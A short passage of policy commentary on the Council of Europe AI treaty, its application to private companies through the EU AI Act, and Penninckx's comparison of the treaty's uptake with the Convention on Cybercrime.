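The EU has declared that it will apply the treaty to private companies through the AI Act. The treaty will therefore probably give a job applicant in Leuven little extra protection against a private company's hiring program, and the weaknesses that Smuha and Yeung describe will carry over.

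Penninckx said only that the AI treaty had the potential to become a global standard. He compared it to the Convention on Cybercrime, which opened for signature in November 2001, entered into force in July 2004, and later attracted many countries outside Europe. By that measure, the AI treaty is not yet unusually slow. Countries outside Europe have signed it, which gives his view some support, but no country has ratified it, so it is not a global standard.
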